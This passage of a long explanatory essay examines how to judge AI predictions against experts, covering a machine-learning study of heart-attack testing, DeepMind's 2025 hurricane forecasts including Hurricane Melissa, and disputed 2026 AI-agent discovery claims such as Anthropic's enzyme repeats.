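A held-out test can use only the first row, where the model is exactly right whether or not the doctors are right. External validation at another hospital has the same limitation if doctors there also test the patients who look ill.

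The problem was severe in the real data. The 25% of patients set aside to evaluate the model had 266 positive tests. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would have produced another 2,738. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible.

The researchers could also measure part of what the doctors had seen. The main model did not use ECGs from the visit because many patients had none. When the researchers added the ECG for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. So the doctors had good reasons for some of their decisions, and the model had overestimated the risk. Doctors also have information besides the ECG that the model lacks.

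The researchers therefore used the model to pick out groups of patients, then looked at what had happened to each group instead of assuming the predictions were true. This works even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model may miss groups that doctors treat wrongly, but any bad outcomes in the groups it does pick out are still real.

### Low-risk patients whom doctors tested

The claim that doctors test too many low-risk patients is easier to check, because these patients have results. The study counts a group as over-tested if

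share of tests that lead to treatment < cost of a test ÷ (benefit of treatment − cost of treatment)

For example, if treatment were worth $100,000 more than it cost and a test cost $10,000, at least 10% of tests would have to lead to treatment for testing to be worth its cost. The researchers divided the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk and used clinical trial results to estimate how much treatment would extend their lives.

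| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients at this risk whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life, below the common American limit of $150,000, but 62% of them were above that limit. The doctors' extra information does not justify the tests in the lowest fifth, because the doctors had already used everything they could see and about 99% of those tests still found nothing to treat.

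The calculation depends on what counts as a positive test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed that every positive test leads to treatment, so they used treatment as the label. If cardiologists sometimes insert stents unnecessarily, testing has less benefit than the table suggests, so this error could not explain the apparent over-testing.

A more debatable assumption is that there is no value in learning that a patient is not having a heart attack. Obermeyer notes this feature of the calculation in his slides *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*. A doctor might disagree with it, since a negative result can redirect the search for a diagnosis. Missing a heart attack is also costly for the doctor. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) lists it as still the top malpractice claim.

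The figures in the table also imply that if doctors stopped testing the lowest three fifths, they would avoid 60% of the tests but miss roughly one in six of the blockages they now treat. The lowest fifth accounts for only about 4 of some 260 treated patients. The case for cutting tests is therefore much stronger for the lowest fifth than for the whole 62%, where it depends on how much society will pay for a year of life.

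A small trial supports the idea that some testing is unnecessary. *The HEART Pathway Randomized Trial* assigned 282 patients with possible heart attack symptoms to usual care or to a simple risk score combined with two troponin tests. With the score, 56.7% of patients had a stress test or an X-ray examination of their arteries within 30 days, compared with 68.8% under usual care. None of the patients identified for early discharge had a serious heart problem in that time, but there were only about 56 of them, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

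### High-risk patients whom doctors did not test

For patients without a test result, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for signs of a missed heart attack in the 30 days after the visit. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests and heart attack diagnoses. They used a threshold of 2%, the rate above which scoring rules that emergency doctors already use recommend considering a test.

Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had one of these events, too few to justify testing everyone. The researchers sorted these patients by predicted risk, using the cut-offs that had divided the tested patients into tenths. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had an event, and in the next group 6.8% did. Both groups were small, and the highest-risk one contained only 0.15% of untested patients, or about 90 visits and 14 events in the test data. But the two groups together had about 45 events, a rate of 8.3%, so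 chance is unlikely to explain why they were above 2%.

Billing records could have exaggerated the problem, because hospitals can earn more by recording a more serious diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted a later diagnosis of heart attack only if a troponin test at the time confirmed damage to the heart, according to their 2021 appendix. They also linked the records to Social Security data, because the hospital's files would not show a death at home. They could not see nonfatal events at other hospitals, so the true rates may be higher.

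Doctors might have recognised the danger but not tested a patient because they thought the patient was too frail for treatment. The researchers had already excluded untested patients whose troponin or diagnosis suggested a heart problem. The high-risk patients who remained averaged 58.5 years old, close to the average for tested patients, while patients with known reasons to avoid treatment averaged 68.5.

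They also checked this by looking at patients who had no ECG. A doctor who suspects a blockage will order an ECG even if the patient is too frail for a stent, because the result affects which drugs to give. If a patient had no ECG, the doctor probably never suspected a heart problem. Among the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, 19% had neither a test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these had an event within 30 days, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients in this quarter. The lower rate suggests that doctors had recognised some of the danger, but it is still more than twice the threshold.

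A more serious difficulty is that some later events don't come from a heart attack that the doctor missed. The researchers' equations assume that, blockages aside, every patient has the same chance of an event, but patients with high predicted risk may be sicker in other ways. The model also used a second model's predictions of which untested patients would later have an event, so it had some help in finding people likely to die for any reason. Because the count includes deaths from all causes, a patient with pneumonia who had no ECG and died two weeks later would look like a missed heart attack. The high event rates therefore show that the model had found patients in danger, but not that a heart test would have helped them.

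### Shifts that tested more patients

The best way to find out whether testing helps would be to test some high-risk patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could not do this, so they looked for a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who gets what. Triage nurses are the first to assess arriving patients. One nurse may notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tell the doctor, while another may assume the weather is the cause. Which nurses are on duty should be unrelated to how ill the patient is, after adjusting for the hour, day and season.

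The researchers didn't know which nurses had worked when, but they knew when shifts began and ended. For each patient, they calculated the share of other patients on the same shift whom doctors had tested. They then fitted an equation to 123,289 first visits:

chance of death within a year = a + b × shift's testing rate + c × predicted risk + d × (shift's testing rate × predicted risk) + adjustments for time

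If testing helps high-risk patients more than others, d should be negative. The estimate was −0.43, with a standard error of 0.20 (95% confidence interval about −0.82 to −0.04). The researchers calculated that high-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most had a one-year death rate about 2.5 percentage points lower than those on the shifts that tested least. The overall death rate for high-risk patients was 7.7%. Averaged over all patients, more testing made no detectable difference.

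This comparison avoids the main weakness of the event rates, which is that sicker patients may die more often, because there is no obvious reason for patients to be sicker on one shift than on another. The researchers found no significant differences between high- and low-testing shifts in patients' age, sex, race, income or heart disease risk factors. Predicted risk was very slightly higher on high-testing shifts, which would bias the comparison against the finding.

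The method also assumes that triage staff affect a patient's survival only through these tests. A more attentive team might also notice an infection sooner or send more patients to intensive care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such care should help patients generally, and they found a benefit only in those with a high predicted risk of blockage. But these patients were also the most likely to die, so they had the most to gain from any better care. The reply makes this other explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

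The size of the estimate is harder to believe than its direction. A typical shift saw about 62 patients and tested about two of them, so much of the variation in testing rates came from chance rather than from the staff. In the paper's example, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on a high-testing shift and 16.8% on a low-testing one. If that difference is typical, the estimate implies that three extra tests per 100 patients prevented more than two deaths, which is not credible when fewer than half of such tests find anything to treat.

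By another of the paper's measures, shifts differ much more, ranging from 5.8% to 32.3%. By that measure, doctors prevented one death for every 10 or 11 extra tests, or one for every four or five patients treated. Even this estimate of the benefit is probably too high, given that the study's cost calculation assumes stents remove only a quarter of the harm from a blockage. The confidence interval allows for a smaller benefit.

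The natural experiment provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested, and it leaves the number of missed tests very uncertain. If only the highest-risk fifth of patients benefits, and every shift tested them as often as the highest-testing shifts did, the hospital would add tests equal to 15.6% of those it already does. A less cautious calculation, which assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested ones with the same predicted risk, gives 99.5%. With the 15.6% addition, the hospital would still do 47% fewer tests overall, because it would also stop testing many low-risk patients.

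### The same analysis in national insurance data

Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated parts of the study with a 20% sample of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The sample included 4,425,247 emergency visits from January 2009 to June 2013. They classed 52.6% of tests as over-testing and estimated that the number of tests doctors missed was at least 17.9% of the number they did.

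The first figure is good evidence that over-testing was not limited to one hospital. The second is weaker evidence because the insurance data contained no ECGs, troponin results or arrival times. Without these, the researchers could not check the diagnoses, identify patients doctors had not suspected, or repeat the comparison of shifts.

The event rates also don't show that the model had found patients at unusually high risk. The paper reports that 3.8% of the highest-risk untested patients had a diagnosed event and another 1.5% died, for a total of 5.3%, the same rate it gives for all untested Medicare patients. This is far above the 2% threshold, but the threshold means little here because so many older people have heart problems or die in any given month. The claim that doctors miss high-risk patients therefore depends mainly on evidence from one hospital.

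### Why doctors might overlook these patients

A claim that experts are wrong is easier to believe if it comes with a reason for the mistake. Baicker and Obermeyer's *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care* describes the traditional explanation for unnecessary care, that doctors earn more by providing more of it. Payment could explain why doctors test low-risk patients, but not why they leave high-risk ones untested.

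Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk. They built a series of models, each with more variables than the last. The model that best predicted which patients doctors would test had 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results had 224. Doctors seemed to weigh most of the 49 sensibly but neglect many small signals, particularly in old laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure.

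Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Doctors would more easily overlook a patient whose only sign of risk was years of slightly abnormal blood tests. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory. It compares doctors' decisions with predictions learned from tested patients, so some of the apparent bias could be doctors using information that the model lacked.

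If the explanation is right, simply telling doctors to test less would do harm, because they would cut the most valuable tests along with the wasteful ones. On low-testing shifts, doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, but they also tested far fewer of the highest-risk patients.

### What doctors could still object to

Testing is expensive and can injure patients. Catheterization costs nearly $30,000 and exposes the patient to a large dose of radiation. It can damage an artery or cause a stroke, and the dye can cause kidney failure. A stress test costs about $4,000 and carries little risk, but a positive result leads to catheterization. In the equation for the shifts, more testing was associated with slightly more deaths among patients with very low predicted risk, although the result was not significant at the usual 5% level.

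A doctor may also have had an unrecorded reason for not testing, such as the patient's refusal. The ECG analysis shows that this kind of information mattered, and nobody knows how much more of it there was. The researchers therefore did not recommend testing every patient with a high score. When they estimated how many tests were missed, they assumed that the testing rate for each risk group would rise only to a level that doctors on some shifts had already reached.

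Even identifying who had a test required judgement. Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed 59 billing codes to identify catheterizations and 106 to identify stress tests. The codes change every year, which made testing rates at the same hospital appear to jump in their data. An error in identifying tests could move some patients from the untested to the tested group, but it could produce the natural experiment's result only if it varied closely with the staff's shifts.

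Despite the doctors' objections, there is strong evidence that doctors tested many patients with almost no chance of a treatable blockage. The objections matter more for the claim that doctors missed patients who would have benefited. The evidence for that claim is good enough to justify a trial, but not to replace a doctor's judgement with the model's score.

### Trials since the study

No trial appears to have examined whether doctors save lives by testing the patients this model would flag. Several studies have given doctors related tools or compared such tools with doctors on new patients, but none settles the question.

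RAPIDxAI, summarised by the American College of Cardiology (2024), was the largest heart attack trial of this kind to measure long-term outcomes. It randomly assigned 12 emergency departments in South Australia to use an AI tool or provide standard care, and included 3,029 patients with raised troponin. The tool did not improve outcomes over six months, but according to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), it led doctors to prescribe recommended drugs more often and to choose patients more appropriately for X-ray examination of the arteries. Every patient in the trial had already had a troponin test, whereas doctors had often not ordered one for the disputed patients in the American study.

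2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door to balloon time* describes a trial that randomly assigned 43,234 patients to have their ECGs read with or without an AI system. The system led to faster treatment of severe heart attacks, but it too could not help patients whose doctors never ordered an ECG.

HospiMedica's *Handheld ECG Algorithm Shows Promise for At-Home Heart Attack Risk Assessment* compares an algorithm using a portable ECG device with a panel of physicians. Researchers enrolled 212 emergency patients with chest pain and analysed 184 of them. The algorithm wrongly flagged 19.8% of patients without a heart attack, while the physicians wrongly flagged 55.6%. The article gives these rates but not the number of heart attacks that the algorithm and the physicians missed, and a method can always reduce false alarms by missing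 more cases.

The model in the MARS-ED trial predicted which emergency patients were likely to die, not which had blocked arteries. ReachMD reports that doctors at a Dutch hospital saw its score after making a preliminary plan, and that they changed treatment for only 1 of 644 patients. The score was accurate, with an AUC of 0.84. A trial like this can't show whether the model's predictions or the doctors' judgments were right when they differed, because the doctors almost never acted on the difference.

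By a standard calculation, a trial of the original claim would need around 3,000 patients from the highest-risk fifth to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 7.7% to 5.2%, and many more if the true benefit is smaller. That fifth contained only 0.9% of untested visits, or about 2,150 in more than five years at the hospital.

One trial in preparation may come closer. *HEARTSPOT*, an undated announcement from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes NBER's plans to add a "previously developed AI prediction model" to emergency care and measure its effect on decisions and health. The announcement does not name the model. According to the funding record, NIH's *Project 1* (2024), the money comes from a grant that also supported Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study and runs until August 2029. The project focuses on patients with Alzheimer's disease and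 other dementias, whom the original study excluded where it could identify them. A good result in these patients would show that the tool helps people whose medical history is hard to piece together, but it would not by itself confirm that doctors had overlooked the patients in the original study.

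## AI hurricane forecasts that differ from established models

Forecasters can see within five days which hurricane forecast was closest to the storm's actual path, whereas the heart attack study had to infer what would have happened to patients whom doctors never tested. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, used AI models in its live work for the first time.

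### Two ways to forecast a storm

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere on a grid. A supercomputer uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate the state of every cell a few minutes later, and repeats this until the forecast reaches five days or more. A learned model usually starts from the same kind of grid, but a neural network calculates each step, often several hours long, using patterns from decades of past weather. Forecasters can run either kind of model many times with slight variations to produce an ensemble, whose average is often more accurate than a single run.

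Google DeepMind introduced a cyclone model in June 2025 that produces 50 possible forecasts. It trained the model on past global weather and 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out, but for very different reasons* (2025). James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in the historical record without using any physics.

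Meteorologists had doubts about the AI forecasts because the equations of physics still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a learned pattern may not. Intense hurricanes are also a tiny part of the training data, and a network trained to minimize its average error can do well by predicting something milder than the worst case. Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, had shown a similar weakness. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it predicted typhoon tracks better than physics models overall but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly.

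### The 2025 season

Every six hours during a storm, the Center predicts its position and maximum wind at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare each prediction with the "best track", their reconstruction of what the storm did. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) express the result as skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

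The baseline for tracks is a simple statistical forecast that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. At three days, the average error was 293.5 nautical miles (one is 1.85 km) for the baseline, 66.5 for DeepMind's average (a skill of 77%) and 81.4 for the official forecast (72%). The report compares all models on the same set of forecasts, so skipping difficult storms can't improve a model's score.

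The first table shows average track errors in the Atlantic, in nautical miles.

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA (weighted blend of models) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
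| American physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's for the first three days. They were only slightly smaller by the fourth day, and on the fifth the official forecast and the blend were both slightly more accurate than DeepMind.

For intensity, the errors are in knots of wind speed.

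| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| HAFS-A (regional hurricane physics model) | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| American physics model (GFS) | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| European physics model | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

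DeepMind's model and the official forecast were almost equally accurate at predicting intensity. The European physics model did worse than the baseline one and two days ahead, so having the right equations did not guarantee a useful forecast.

These averages are less certain than the number of forecasts suggests. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way, and the 103 three-day forecasts came from at most 11 storms, because DeepMind's model was not available for the first two of the season's 13. In the eastern Pacific, which provides a separate check, DeepMind's five-day track error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast, but the official intensity forecasts were better at every lead time. DeepMind's track forecasts were therefore strong in both oceans, though at different lead times.

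The forecasters could see DeepMind's output before they wrote the official forecast, so that forecast also doesn't show what people can do without AI. The tables compare the forecasters' combined judgement with one of the sources they used.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also ran its own AI model that season. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that this model predicted hurricane tracks better than the Centre's physics model but had basically no skill at predicting intensity. The training labels may explain why it was less successful than DeepMind's model. Developers usually train global models on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid. The grid is too coarse to capture a hurricane's small core, so even a model that reproduces these labels perfectly will underestimate the intensity of strong storms.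 DeepMind also trained its model on cyclone records, which list estimated peak winds.

### Hurricane Melissa

National Hurricane Center forecasters explain each forecast in a signed discussion. When Tropical Storm Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, with winds of 45 knots, the American GFS model predicted that it would turn northeast over Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Most other forecasts predicted that it would stay in the Caribbean and stall or drift west. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), the Center favoured a stall or westward drift and expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid".

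*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025) gives a physical reason for the split. If the storm became strong and upright, the winds higher in the atmosphere would carry it northeast. If wind shear (a change in the wind with height) kept it weak and lopsided, it would stall and then drift west. The forecaster expected the shear to continue, so he leaned towards the western track. Because aircraft could measure the storm's structure, forecasters could check the assumption behind each track before they knew where the storm would go.

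On the morning of 22 October, the average of DeepMind's runs switched to the northeastern track, and many of the runs had Melissa hitting Hispaniola. DeepMind's was the season's most reliable track model, but the forecaster, Philippe Papin, doubted the northeastern track. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025), he noted that an aircraft had found the storm still tilted by wind shear. He kept his forecast close to the European physics model's track but placed it slightly farther east "out of respect" for DeepMind's model.

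The next afternoon, DeepMind's average abruptly moved to the southwestern side of the forecasts, as *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) records. Melissa drifted west, turned north, and struck western Jamaica on 28 October, without ever going to Hispaniola. Papin had been right to resist the model on the 22nd, although the models he preferred had faults too. Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that the European Centre's physics and AI ensembles both had the storm turning north too early.

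Papin ended up forecasting a weaker storm than most of DeepMind's runs did. On 23 October Melissa was a disorganised storm with 40-knot winds, but all 50 runs predicted it would become a major hurricane (Category 3 or above). Papin forecast 125 knots, a strong Category 4, within four days. Two days later about 40 of the 50 runs reached Category 5, which begins at 137 knots. Papin predicted a peak of 135 knots, writing in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain.

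By 26 October, two regional physics models also showed Melissa reaching Category 5. *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025) predicted a peak of 140 knots offshore and a landfall just below Category 5. According to preliminary figures in Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Melissa made landfall at 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record, and killed 93 people across the Caribbean. Reinhart, a specialist at the National Hurricane Center, credits the Center with giving nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. But the Center's discussions of 25 and 26 October both predicted an upper-end Category 4 landfall, so the claim fits its forecast of peak intensity better than its forecast of intensity at landfall in Jamaica.

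An official forecast may also be lower than the forecaster's own best estimate. On 22 October, Papin raised the predicted wind less than some models suggested because of "continuity constraints" with the previous forecast. The Center avoids sudden jumps so that people can plan, and Cangialosi and colleagues treat consistency as a separate measure of quality. Someone comparing a model with an expert should therefore ask whether the expert was giving only a best estimate or also had to meet other requirements.

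The last disagreement about Melissa's strength probably made little difference to the advice, because forecasters could warn of the danger without settling which prediction was right. On 25 October, the National Hurricane Center was already telling Jamaicans to finish their preparations that day and warning that the landfall could be the island's strongest on record. Two days later, it wrote that whether Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 4 or a Category 5 hurricane made no practical difference, because both would cause catastrophic wind damage.

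Reinhart reports that, over the whole storm, DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones and much better than those of any other individual model. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than those of every model for the first four days. Papin's caution about Category 5 was a mistake, but using the best model's intensity forecasts instead of his would not have improved accuracy on average.

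### What one correct forecast can show

If 40 of 50 runs reach Category 5, a simple estimate of the chance is 80%. Melissa's strength cannot show whether 80% was right, because a forecast of 60% or 100% would also have favored Category 5. To distinguish between these forecasts, forecasters need many storms and a score that rewards them for reporting the probabilities they believe.

One such score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 80 of 100 storms like Melissa reach Category 5. A forecaster who always gives 80% scores 0.04 on each of the 80 and 0.64 on each of the other 20, an average of 0.16. One who always gives 100% averages 0.20, and one who always gives 50% averages 0.25. But on a single storm that does reach Category 5, the overconfident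 forecaster who gave 100% gets a perfect score of 0.

A related measure, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up this squared difference over every possible threshold, such as every wind speed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used it to test three learned models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use improved on the European physics ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is evidence that good global averages don't always hide poor cyclone forecasts. However, the storm strengths these models produced stayed close to those in the reanalysis, so the problem with the training labels remained.

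DeepMind's track forecasts have continued to perform well in a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports data from Franklin showing that, up to 10 September, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official forecast and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. These figures are preliminary, and the Center normally publishes its own verification after the season. By then, Google was also showing an experimental 64-run system. Forecasters would need to score a new version separately, because results from an earlier version don't establish how accurate the new one is.

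### Storms missing from the training data

A hurricane season tests a model only on the storms that happen to form. To test a model on storms stronger than any in its training data, researchers can remove strong storms from that data, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A grey swan is an event that is possible but so rare that the records contain no example.

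Researchers trained separate copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one copy on all the data. For another, they removed every cyclone of Category 3 or above worldwide. For the others, they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested all the copies on Category 5 storms from later years.

The copy trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. The copies whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean still had some skill at forecasting them there, which suggests they could apply what they learned from another ocean. All the copies were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so an average score could not have revealed which copy would fail.

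The same thing could happen with a seasonal average of hurricane forecasts. Suppose an established model misses by 50 miles on each of 200 forecasts. A new model misses by 40 miles on 196 of them and by 100 miles on the four that concern an unprecedented storm. The new model's average error is 41.2 miles, about 18% better, even though its error is twice as large on the storm where people most need a warning.

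The forecast of Melissa does not resolve Sun and colleagues' concern either, because they asked about kinds of storm with no examples in the training data. Melissa was extremely strong, but the 45 years of cyclone records used to train DeepMind's model include other Category 5 hurricanes, and Melissa's landfall winds only equalled the record. The forecast shows that the model could handle a rare kind of storm of which it had some examples.

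The study's test may also be harder than any forecast the models will need to make soon. After storms of Category 3 and above were removed from the training data, the strongest remaining storms had winds of about 95 knots, at least 40 knots below those in the test. The next record hurricane will probably exceed the old record by much less. The study did not test DeepMind's cyclone model, which came out later and was trained on records of storm strength that a reanalysis lacks.

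But other evidence makes the concern hard to dismiss. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cites both Sun's study and a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues as finding substantial shortcomings in forecasts of extremes. Zhang's study concludes, as its title states, that physics-based models outperform AI on record-breaking weather.

Physics models can also fail on extreme storms. Magnusson and Prates report that some of the European physics runs predicted Melissa's rapid strengthening, while the Centre's AI ensemble missed it entirely. But none of those runs predicted a central pressure below 900 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm), and Reinhart gives the actual minimum as 892 hPa. A forecaster facing an unprecedented storm has no method with a proven record, so agreement between methods with different weaknesses is especially valuable. The regional physics models that also predicted Category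 5 on 26 October therefore supported DeepMind's forecast better than another network trained on the same records would have.

Developers in other fields can copy Sun's design. A hospital could leave the most severely ill patients out of the training data and check whether the model rates them as high-risk, or leave out patients with one disease and see how the model classifies them. A random held-out test cannot show how a model handles unfamiliar cases, because the training data will contain cases similar to those in the test.

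### What slower fields lack

Forecasters came to trust DeepMind's model within a single season. By 25 October, Papin was giving weight to the AI models' tracks because, he wrote, they had been the best of the season so far. The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and each one could be checked within days. Models that predict civil wars can't be tested this quickly because civil wars are too rare, and *Nature* took four years to retract the cancer study.

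The forecasts were also fixed and public before the outcome, so the outcome could not leak into them. The Center scores the original forecast even if it issues a special update when a storm changes unexpectedly. The researchers who trained the cancer classifiers, by contrast, already had the answers for every sample, so the answers could leak into the inputs.

Hurricane forecasters also see the outcome of every storm, whether or not they believed the model, and the forecast cannot change the storm's path. In hospitals, by contrast, doctors' decisions can affect both who gets tested and what happens to them. Forecasters can judge a forecast's accuracy from the storm itself but not from the death toll, because a forecast that persuades people to leave the coast can lower the number of deaths.

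The National Hurricane Center judges its forecasts against a best track that its own staff produce, but outsiders can check its averages because it publishes the errors of individual official Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970. The best track is a smoothed path that may differ from a storm's exact position by 5 to 10 miles, which is small compared with a three-day forecast error of 66 or 81 miles.

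Forecasters kept running the physics models while they learned how much to trust DeepMind's model. When the two disagreed, a forecaster who knew the storm could weigh both forecasts and had to explain the choice publicly. Hospitals can do part of this by running a model on live cases without showing doctors its output.

Even hurricane forecasters must wait a long time for evidence about storms outside the historical record. The 2025 season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest total for the Atlantic, but provided no clear test of the failure Sun and colleagues found.

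## Two discoveries claimed for AI agents in September 2026

DeepMind's cyclone model could not have learned Hurricane Melissa's path from its training data, because the storm had not formed yet. Nobody can be as sure about a large language model, a program that learns to write and answer questions from enormous amounts of text. A discovery it produces may already be in a paper, patent or private draft that it learned from.

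OpenAI had a simple case of this in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the announcement.

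The solutions were right, but they weren't new, and GPT-5 had looked them up. It takes separate evidence to show that a finding is true, that it is new and that the model reached it independently. In September 2026 two AI companies announced much bigger discoveries, and outside researchers challenged both.

### A repeating pattern beside an enzyme gene

On 23 September Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. An agent is a language model that can run programs, search databases and choose its next step without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' part in the search as "only high-level direction".

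According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), Anthropic told the agents to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that nobody had characterised. The scientists also supplied five examples, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that they did not describe their exact prompts. The wording matters because a prompt that mentioned repeats would have given away part of the answer.

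About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and wrote a report on each. While examining raw DNA, one agent flagged a stretch that repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, beside two genes. One gene encodes an enzyme called a reverse transcriptase, and the other encodes a protein of unknown function. Yoon and colleagues call the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. Biologists already knew of the enzyme from a jumbo phage, a virus with an unusually large genome, so the claim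 concerns the repeats and the second gene. The layout resembles CRISPR, a set of repeats in bacterial DNA that biologists first noticed as an oddity and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary search software misses such patterns because it sorts genes by features that a person has listed in advance. An expert reading the sequences can spot something not on the list, but no expert can read billions of them. The team wanted to see whether agents could notice such oddities too.

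### What the laboratory evidence shows

When the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats produce large amounts of RNA, in separate pieces that correspond to the repeating units. Goel says Anthropic's first experiments found these separate short RNAs, but at least some of the RNA evidence came from other researchers. The Irish Times reports that the agents retrieved the raw data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages.

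This is good evidence that the repeats are active, but nobody has shown what they do, as Anthropic acknowledges. Even so, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the system "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Measurements of RNA can't support that claim. Biologists could test the function by deleting the repeats from the virus and seeing what it can no longer do, or by mixing the purified enzyme with the RNA and checking whether it makes DNA copies. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

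### Mestre's unpublished work

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. He told the New York Times that he had first come across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes he found. The filing is by ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised.

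The team had published nothing about the systems, but it had used Claude for much of the work. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on jumbotrons, and he and his colleagues had uploaded more details while using it for administrative tasks.

Mestre's complaint makes the finding more likely to be true, because he says he saw the same repeats first and, as a rival, has no reason to help Anthropic. Other biologists can also look for the repeats in the public DNA sequences.

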